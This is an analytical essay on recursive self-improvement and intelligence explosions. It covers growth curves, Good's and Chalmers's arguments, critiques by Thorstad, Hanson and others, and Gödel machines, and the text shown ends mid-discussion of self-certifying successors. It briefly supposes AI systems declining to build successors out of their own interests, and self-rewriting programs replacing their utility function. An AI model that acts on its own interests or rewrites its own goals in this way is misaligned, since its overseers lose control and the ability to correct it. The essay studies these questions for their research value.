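# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what has been derived, what has been measured, and where the premises are stated

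## What does the claim say, and what would it take to derive it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965. The name came later, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. For decades no system could plausibly attempt this. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for their next models, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

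Some people who accept that the loop exists expect it to make AI progress rapid and ever faster, while others do not. Much of the disagreement comes from using "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different claims.

### How AI systems get better

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model. Computers run it on text or practice tasks, score its output, and shift the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. A training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

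Training a model takes computation ("compute"), which specialised chips provide, and algorithms, which here means the model's design and training procedure. Researchers look for better algorithms largely by experiment. They train one small model with a proposed change and one without it, compare the two, and guess whether the gain will hold at full size. Compute is therefore used to train the next model, run experiments, and run finished models, some of which now do research.

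Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI performance a given amount of computation yields. One simple gauge, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

This matters for the feedback loop because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and other software drive the acceleration while the stock of chips stays fixed.

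### The process and the outcome

An intelligence explosion is an outcome in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability rise far and at an accelerating rate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it may set off, and a "singularity" as the supposed end state. Someone can claim that the mechanism exists without claiming anything about how fast AI improves or how much of the work people still do.

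In practice, many writers include one or the other in their definition of the term. Two of the people who wrote the economists' paper distinguish three uses in a research note at METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Some people count any feedback from AI to AI development. Others require feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential, and others require development with no human involvement. Because of these differences, they gave up on "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

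Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on the definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. That is enough to meet the first definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, used both senses within the same month. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity.

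### What is the "self"?

The word "self" is also ambiguous, which matters because the things it could refer to improve by different means and meet different obstacles.

The "self" in self-improvement might be a single model that rewrites its own workings. According to *recursive self improvement is three different things*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many people have only this in mind, although nobody knows how capable a system would need to be to start such a process or how fast it would run. The self might instead be a model together with its harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and surrounding code that let it carry out tasks as an agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call an agent's editing of its own harness the most concrete form of an AI rewriting itself. That kind of change is quick and needs few resources.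 Or the self might be a whole company, with its models, chips and staff, in which case the loop also has to wait for experiments, training runs and management decisions.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that improvement requires something to supply a signal of what counts as better. A test that marks answers right or wrong can supply that signal for code and mathematics, but it can't choose a worthwhile research question. If people still make that choice, a definition of the "self" that excludes them is incomplete.

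One reply is to define "self" more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whatever its parts. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a broader definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He deliberately includes cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, as well as both systems that edit their own files and systems that build an entirely new one. The gains can explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or soon fizzle out.

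With a definition this wide, calling something recursive self-improvement conveys very little. That seems an acceptable drawback, because it prevents anyone from building a conclusion about speed or autonomy into the name. It also turns Salvaggio's objection into an answerable question about which parts of the loop still need people and how much they slow it down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement to specify the degree and location of human involvement.

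### Four claims in one

The full prediction, that AI will improve AI and progress will therefore run away, contains four claims:

1. AI contributes to AI research.
2. Better AI contributes more.
3. The gains outrun the growing difficulty of research.
4. The process goes far and fast before it meets a limit.

The first claim can be true and the last false. Suppose an AI system scores 100 on a capability scale and helps its developers build a successor that scores 110. The successor helps them gain another 5 points, and the system after that 2.5, with each gain half the one before. Every system helps improve the next, yet the score never reaches 120. The second claim may hold too, with each system a better researcher than its predecessor. The gains still shrink because the remaining ideas become harder to find faster than the researchers become better at finding them.

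AI that contributes to AI research will not automatically go on to contribute more, either. A model can get better at the tasks that developers train it on without getting better at research, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a rising share of work done by AI does not by itself show that improvement will be sustained. Feedback already occurs in other technologies; Chan and colleagues observe that better computer chips run better chip-design tools. They think AI could differ because, as it takes over a growing share of research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger part of the work that produces the next advance. They list four frictions that work against this: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps, such as long training runs, that take time regardless of the researcher's ability.

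Splitting the prediction this way shows where people disagree. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building models. But he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because friction grows as companies add more agents and compute. Evidence that AI writes a lot of code at an AI company doesn't contradict his position, because he disputes whether the gains will keep outpacing the difficulty of further progress, not whether AI contributes.

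### What "accelerating" means

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares three hypothetical quantities that all start at 100 and reach 125 after a year.

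| Years | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 150 | 156 | 167 |
| 3 | 175 | 195 | 250 |
| 4 | 200 | 244 | 500 |
| 4.9 | 223 | 298 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 225 | 305 | no finite value |

The exponential column keeps doubling about every 3.1 years. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes 2.5 years, the second 1.25 years, and the third a little over seven months.

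One equation covers all three kinds of growth. The quantity A grows at a speed of k × A^p, where k is a constant. If p = 0, the speed is constant and growth is linear. If p = 1, the speed is proportional to A and growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic; the last column of the table is for p = 2.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises without limit, but the quantity is finite at every date. Rising growth rates alone therefore do not show that a quantity will reach infinity in finite time.

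Danger or disruption doesn't require any of these exotic curves either. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and then added no more speed, society would get a decade of progress every year with no change in the underlying shape of the curve. That could count as an intelligence explosion for Chan and colleagues, who define one as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would not meet the definition used by Cunningham and colleagues, which requires capabilities to go to infinity in finite time.

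Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects progress to reach infinity. A hyperbola may describe real progress well for a while and then fail as progress nears a ceiling, perhaps set by the training data, silicon chips, the neural network approach, or the limits of any possible intelligence. The equation with p above 1 contains no ceiling, so someone who claims that the process goes far has to argue separately that the ceiling is high.

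### Three kinds of support

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Consider an argument with two premises. The first is that each system improves on its predecessor, and then makes its successor better by at least as many points. The second is that the first gain was above zero. The conclusion is that the score will eventually pass any given level if the series never stops. This argument is valid, but whether it is sound depends on the first premise, which is a bold assumption. If that premise is weakened to "each system makes its successor better by some amount", the argument becomes invalid, because in the series that never reaches 120 the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

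In the simplest model that Cunningham and colleagues build, the number of researchers stays fixed, and the outcome depends on how much a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the rate of further improvement. If that rate rises by less than 1%, growth peters out. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, progress keeps speeding up without extra researchers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. These conditional results can be proved from the model's assumptions alone, but finding out which case describes actual AI research requires evidence.

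Inference from measurements is supposed to settle that question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI automating research tasks, estimates the model's inputs from data on recent AI progress, and runs the model many times with input values drawn from their uncertainty ranges. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. This figure depends on all of the model's assumptions and is affected by noise in the data, so it should not be read simply as a 49% forecast. One input, the rate at which efficiency improves, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

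Measurement also has a limit that better data would not remove. The three columns of the table agree exactly after one year and differ by only 17 points after two. Ord argues more generally that, unless one assumes the form of the equation in advance, returns observed over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because later returns can offset earlier ones. He would still treat strong returns as limited evidence for an explosion and weak returns as limited evidence against one.

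### When a premise is open to inspection

All three kinds of support rest on premises, and a reader can check a premise only if someone has written it down. Lambert states the premises of the position he rejects, which he says needs a closed loop, gains that amplify, and no loss of efficiency.

The premise must also be definite enough to be false. "AI capability is growing exponentially" often is not, because the shape of the growth depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the standard scale of playing strength. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim about the shape of progress is therefore of little use without a scale and a reason for choosing it.

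Finally, the premise needs to be tied to data that outsiders can see, and the companies control most of that data. Salvaggio reports that when METR estimated how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in their survey, because they can observe practice inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories publish. Cunningham and colleagues list the missing figures that would help most, including the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, which is closely related to the input that contributes most to the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations.

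## Does the conclusion follow from I. J. Good's argument?

The oldest argument for an intelligence explosion uses no data at all. It takes up a few sentences of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, began with a definition and reasoned from it. With the steps numbered, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
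2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 very nearly follows from the two before it. The philosopher David Chalmers fills in a missing detail in *The Singularity* (2010). If humans designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design something better than anything humans can, and so something better than itself. This assumes that a better designer produces better designs, not just the same designs sooner or more cheaply. A genius has no advantage over a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because both play perfectly. Similarly, if humans had already built the best machine that can exist, an ultraintelligent designer could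 not improve on it.

Step 4 does not follow. One better machine is not an explosion, and to get from one to the other Good needed at least four more premises, which he did not state:

5. Design ability keeps rising with intelligence. Good's definition guarantees this for the first machine only.
6. The step repeats, so that the better machine designs a better one still. Ord points out that Good left this implicit.
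7. The improvements do not shrink too fast from one machine to the next.
8. Each step is quick. A process that needs a thousand years per machine is no explosion.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on the 2010 article, Chalmers retells an argument from a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley talk, which shows that Good's wording alone doesn't establish his conclusion. The argument defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. We may be unable to train a superteacher in the first place, or a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Anyone who thinks machine design is different has to explain which of these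 obstacles it avoids, and Good's four lines don't provide that explanation.

### How a rising series can stall

The premise about shrinking improvements is the easiest one to overlook. Every machine can beat its predecessor while the total stays under a ceiling, as in the series that never reaches 120. Chalmers gives the example of gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which never take capability more than about 21% above where it started. A bigger first gain still leaves a ceiling. If the starting score is 100, the first gain is 50 points and each later gain is half the last, the score approaches 200 but never reaches it.

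A constant 10% gain per generation has no such ceiling. It doubles capability in eight generations and multiplies it a hundredfold in 49. The table also includes intermediate cases because they pose problems for both sides of the debate.

| Improvement at each generation | Generations to double | Generations to reach 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (each half the last) | never | never |
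| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the generation's number) | about 620 | about 60 billion billion |
| 10% every time | 8 | 49 |
| 10%, 12%, 14.4%, … (each a fifth larger than the last) | 6 | 14 |

In the second row, the improvements keep shrinking forever, yet capability eventually passes any given level. Shrinking gains therefore don't prove that a ceiling exists. But growth without a ceiling isn't necessarily an explosion, since one doubling here takes 620 generations.

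The table counts generations, and a generation can take any length of time. Chalmers describes the extreme case, in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last and also runs twice as fast. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years, though he adds that physics would stop this well short of infinity. If each round instead took twice as long as the one before, starting from a single year, the eight rounds of 10% gains needed for one doubling of intelligence would take 255 years. The two cases differ only in how long the rounds take, and Good's definition does not include the premise that each round is quick.

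### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers set out to state the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++.

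Chalmers's argument has three premises, and the conclusion follows from them. He supports the first by citing the evolution of human intelligence without foresight and the prospect of simulating a brain in detail. The other two involve self-improvement.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers argues that developers will produce AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, he notes, because parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because making the simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Machine learning does look extendible, since developers can improve the learning procedure and run it for longer. This step of his argument needs only a small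 extension, enough to exceed the most intelligent human.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is a precise version of Good's argument. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose humans score 100 on some scale and the best machine they can design scores 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so by the thesis, the best machine it can design is at least 10% better than the best humans can design, which gives a score of at least 121. The next scores at least 133. By mathematical induction, every later machine is also at least 10% more intelligent than the one before it, so with enough steps the series passes any level, including the one that counts as AI++.

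If the thesis is weakened so that 10% more intelligence makes a designer only 5% better, the machine at 110 designs one at 115.5. That machine is only 5% more intelligent than its designer, so its own best design is only 2.5% better again. The series then has the ceiling shown in the first row of the table, though the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that Chalmers's argument fails because a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since each machine must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. He was right about the logic, because McDermott's series makes the premise that another such machine will always follow false, but doesn't make the argument invalid. However, Chalmers assumes this fixed minimum increase. He went on to call the proportionality thesis the key issue, and said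 he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

The thesis only has to hold for some type of machine that can keep producing more of its own type, not for every possible machine. It also needs to hold only until those machines reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 rounds of 10% improvement are enough, even if returns collapse at the fiftieth.

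The argument can even be stated without the word "intelligence." Chalmers restates it for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers may be able to build still better programmers. An explosion in programming would matter to everyone else to the extent that other abilities, such as those in science or warfare, increase along with it. This version avoids the objection that intelligence is not one thing, but it adds a premise about which abilities increase together, which Chalmers calls an open question.

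He also acknowledges that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive sense of what more intelligence is. That is reasonable, but it means the central premise is neither true nor false until someone picks a scale.

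Every step in Chalmers's argument also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as war, a shortage of energy or money, or a government decision to prevent the work. The machines themselves might also decline to build successors, perhaps because their designers made them that way or because they judge that successors would not serve their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational obstacles are the most likely defeaters. The qualification lets him move from "could design" to "will design", a step Good took without defending it. It also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Chalmers concedes that a lack of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. If a chip shortage counts as a defeater, slow progress caused by one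 is not a counterexample to his argument.

He claims little about timing. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades, and he allows that the whole sequence may take centuries. Fitting 49 generations into thirty years would require each to take about seven months. To support his claim about timing, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains do. But faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a generation, not a three-month training run.

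### From intelligence to returns on effort

Good's argument left open how much further improvement each improvement would produce, a gap that was known by 2013. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with a nuclear reactor.

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For improvements, k can stand for the size of each gain relative to the one before, so the halving gains in the table have a k of one half and the constant 10% gains have a k of exactly 1. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that k is at least 1.

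The reactor also shows why speed needs a separate premise. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, the first to sustain a chain reaction, ran in 1942 with a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the breakdown of short-lived by-products, and k would have been below 1 without them. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, but his account of a rapid takeoff requires both a k well above 1 and a short delay. He expects an AI to get the short delay by rewriting its own software instead of waiting for new chip factories.

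Yudkowsky also thinks Good's starting point is much too high. A machine that far surpasses every human at everything would be enough to start an explosion, but he expects that a far less capable one could do it. Chalmers likewise notes that the process could in principle begin below human level, if a system could improve itself at all.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives it as:

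rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. If the AI does the designing, so that effort rises in step with its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, which may be quite slow. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the effort needed for the next unit, growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

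The fraction is close to a definition, so the controversy is about whether recalcitrance falls. Bostrom's main numerical support for a fall comes from Moore's law, the long trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. He supposes that capability doubles every eighteen months, including gains from better software, while people put in roughly constant effort. He correctly infers that the effort needed for each added unit of capability must then be falling in inverse proportion to capability.

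Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects both suppositions. By 2014 the chip industry needed about eighteen times as much research to keep the trend going as it had in 1971, so effort was not constant. Intelligence also did not grow as fast as the number of transistors. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, and it is hard to say in what sense computers became that much more intelligent.

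Of these two corrections, the one about effort weakens Bostrom's argument much less than Thorstad suggests. If the transistor count doubles every two years for 43 years, both the count and the number added each year grow about three-million-fold. Effort grew only eighteenfold, so the effort needed to add one transistor fell steeply. Recalcitrance is this effort per unit of improvement, so it fell too, even though each doubling took more effort. Yudkowsky had noted the same pattern in 2013, writing that investment in chips grew exponentially but the chips' power grew faster. The case against Bostrom therefore has to rest on the other correction, that intelligence lags far behind hardware. If it does, the effort per unit of intelligence may well have risen while the effort per transistor fell.

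### Objections to the growth premises

Thorstad's paper is the most thorough argument against the premises about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach human-level intelligence, but he denies that improvements will stay large through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence for proportionality too thin. Chalmers had argued that small differences in design ability produce large differences in what people design. His example was that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence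 about intelligence. Both objections seem right. Chalmers can avoid the second by using his version of the argument about design ability alone, but Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example doesn't show someone with design ability creating a system that also has it.

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors under fairly steady pressure, and the move from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the move from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, he argues, the later step should have taken far longer. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also covers only the rise to human intelligence, while the dispute is about what happens above that level.

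Thorstad also has general reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and a cleverer angler doesn't remove the difficulty of catching the rest. Ord's analysis contains an answer, though he does not address it to Thorstad. More efficient AI lets the same chips do more research, so each gain in efficiency also increases the research effort available for finding the next. Whether growth speeds up or dies away depends on which effect is stronger, and economists' models that include depletion can produce either result. Thorstad acknowledges that several defenders of an explosion already include it. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that k stays above 1, but doesn't prove that it won't.

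Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but it only caps the speed, so Thorstad goes too far when he writes in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. Yudkowsky's general answer to obstacles is that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium bricks, looks for ways round them and puts its effort where the return is highest. That is a fair point about bottlenecks that can be avoided, but it doesn't help if the slow tenth is an experiment that can't be skipped or sped up.

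Of the objections to Good's argument, physical limits are the easiest for both sides to accept. Thorstad says that every growth process eventually runs into finite resources and the laws of physics, as chip-making has with transistors only about ten atoms across. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to McDermott, observes that an explosion does not require endless growth, only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. A limit exists, but the force of the objection depends on how far above human intelligence it is. Thorstad's chip-making examples don't show where that limit is, and Chalmers judges what is plausible without giving an estimate.

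Thorstad's remaining argument about growth is that performance improves much more slowly than hardware. He reports that exponentially more computation has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess and Go results use Elo ratings, so they would look exponential on a scale of odds, as in Ord's chess example. Thorstad invites defenders to name a better measure and says that nobody has yet produced a plausible one. Yudkowsky accepts the finding for a fixed chess program on faster hardware, but notes that programs changed as well. Deep Blue, the IBM machine of the 1990s, had a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on an ordinary Intel processor. Recursive self-improvement works on the programs, so results for a fixed program on better hardware are only indirect evidence about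 it.

Thorstad backs these objections with a demand for extraordinary evidence, because sustained accelerating growth is rare. In the working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", but in the published version he calls them "undersupported". The later, more careful word fits his arguments better, since they show that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't adequately supported their premises, not that the premises are false. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of demand because how rare an event seems depends on what you compare it with. He argues that an intelligence explosion seems to have no chance if you compare it with past prophecies of a new world, but that comparing it with the arrival of agriculture or with Moore's law gives different answers, and that people find the answer from their own chosen comparison obvious.

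In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, disputed the premise that design ability rises with intelligence. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a situation, including a body and a culture as well as a brain, so a better brain alone does not make a much better designer. He added that science already improves itself, since its results help scientists do more science, and that its progress looks roughly linear despite exponentially growing effort.

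Chalmers had answered an earlier form of the point about bodies and culture by arguing that if they matter, developers can give an AI a body or a society of other AIs. The point about science is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky held in 2013 that all known technological progress came from essentially the same human brain, because people could never reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains or better mental algorithms. On this view, science is a feedback loop with its most important link missing. Scientists did get better instruments and computers from their discoveries, however, so the example still shows that a partly closed loop can run for centuries without exploding. We can't tell from the history of science whether closing the rest of the loop would change that.

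The economist Robin Hanson objects on different grounds. He and Yudkowsky began a long public debate in late 2008, and one of Hanson's contributions is titled "What Core Argument?" By Yudkowsky's account, which Hanson has not confirmed, Hanson reasons from the world economy. Billions of clever people have been reinvesting their discoveries for decades, and the result has been roughly exponential growth, a k just above 1. In this account, moving from brains to silicon gives no reason to expect anything else, and any single AI would contribute only a small part of the total. Hanson does expect fast growth, and has predicted that the world economy will come to double every month to a year, but he disputes the idea of one machine getting far ahead of everyone else by improving itself.

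Yudkowsky's reply is again that the economy has never been able to upgrade the minds that run it, so estimates based on its record will be too low for AI. When he complained that Hanson's growth models leave out smarter minds, Hanson answered that one can leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the omission predictably biased the result downwards. Neither had a measurement of k for machines that do research.

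In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson made the opposite complaint, that the conclusion is too weak to matter. He argued that humanity might reach superintelligence anyway, because IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture develops too. Chalmers replied that this rate would add 90 points in three centuries, which might yield the equivalent of AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a mouse and a human. Much of the claim is therefore about timing, for which Good gave no argument.

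### How far deduction goes

It follows deductively that machines will soon be far more intelligent than people if four premises hold: each improvement in a designer brings at least a proportionate improvement in what it can design, this continues for enough rounds, the rounds are short, and nothing stops the work.

It also shows that two popular arguments are invalid. One is that progress will explode because each AI will build a better one, and the halving series is a counterexample. The other is that progress cannot explode because research has diminishing returns, but the researchers' growing ability may outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

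Nobody can deduce the value of k from logic alone. Fermi could calculate in advance that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks because physicists already understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky, who believes in the intelligence explosion, concedes that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do a similar calculation. Some of the facts he collected about returns on thinking and research show exponential gains, while others show linear gains or barely any, and he concluded that no single law covers them.

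## What has been proved about programs that rewrite themselves?

A program is a mathematical object even when it edits its own code, so logic can settle some questions about self-improvement. Logic alone can't tell us how large the returns on AI research will be. One well-known theorem guarantees that a certain self-rewriting program never makes a change that it would have done better to postpone. Other theorems limit what a program can gain from rewriting itself or from training on its own output. People on both sides of the debate cite these results, often claiming more than the mathematics supports.

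### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its programmer supplies axioms, the statements from which every proof starts. These describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, the rules of probability, and whatever the programmer knows about the environment. They also define a utility function, a formula that scores how well things go, typically by the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

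The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add only axioms, consequences of earlier lines, and facts that the machine has read from its own memory, including its latest inputs from the outside world.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate rewrite, which is new code that could replace some or all of the machine's software.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends with one particular statement: that switching to the new code at a given moment has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and searching on.
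4. If it does, and that moment has not yet passed, the machine runs the new code. Otherwise it goes on searching.

The new code may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or the axioms. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the replacement scores better under the old one.

Small rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. An agent running on a Gödel machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may quickly prove that leaving now is better than staying at home.

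### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main theorem applies to any utility function that can be stated formally, provided that the axioms are consistent. Every rewrite the machine makes is then "globally optimal", by which he means that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one.

In the proof, the machine compares only two options, switching now and continuing to search. The value of continuing to search already includes every better rewrite that the searcher would find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, the statement that switching now is better would be false, and the machine should be unable to prove it. The machine therefore never gives up a larger gain later for a small one now.

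This argument requires the axioms to be true as well as consistent. Consistent axioms can still describe the wrong hardware or the wrong environment, and the machine could then prove false statements and make harmful rewrites.

Even with true axioms, the theorem doesn't guarantee that useful proofs exist, and it still holds for a Gödel machine that never finds one and so never changes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove.

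The search may also take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and longer programs get much smaller shares. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions, so that each extra instruction cuts a program's share to a tenth, and the program that writes the right proof needs only a thousand steps. On a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second, the search takes about a day if that program is 20 instructions long and about 30 million years if it is 30 instructions long. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can prove the value of a faster searcher and switch to it, but it has to find that proof with the slow searcher. He ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a practical machine should have as axioms so that it doesn't have to prove them.

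An optimal rewrite also does not have to make the machine more capable. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where repeating one simple action as fast as possible, forever, earns the most reward. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and never improve again. In the previous section's reactor comparison, the theorem does not determine k, the size of each gain relative to the last, or the delay between gains.

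Schmidhuber plays down the limits of proof by arguing that humans share them. If no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, he writes, "then humans cannot do much either." This is his weakest argument, because people often adopt improvements without proof. AI developers keep a change if it does well in small-scale trials, though they have no axioms from which to prove that a new training method will make a language model a better programmer. Schmidhuber correctly points out that a proof can concern expected utility, with uncertainty written into the axioms, but someone would then need to know the right probabilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that rewrites its own code, replaces proof with testing, so its rewrites are not guaranteed to be useful.

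### Why a program can't easily certify its successor

An agent that requires proof has a further problem when it builds another agent like itself. Suppose it acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor is meant to find actions the original could not. So the agent needs a general argument: the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

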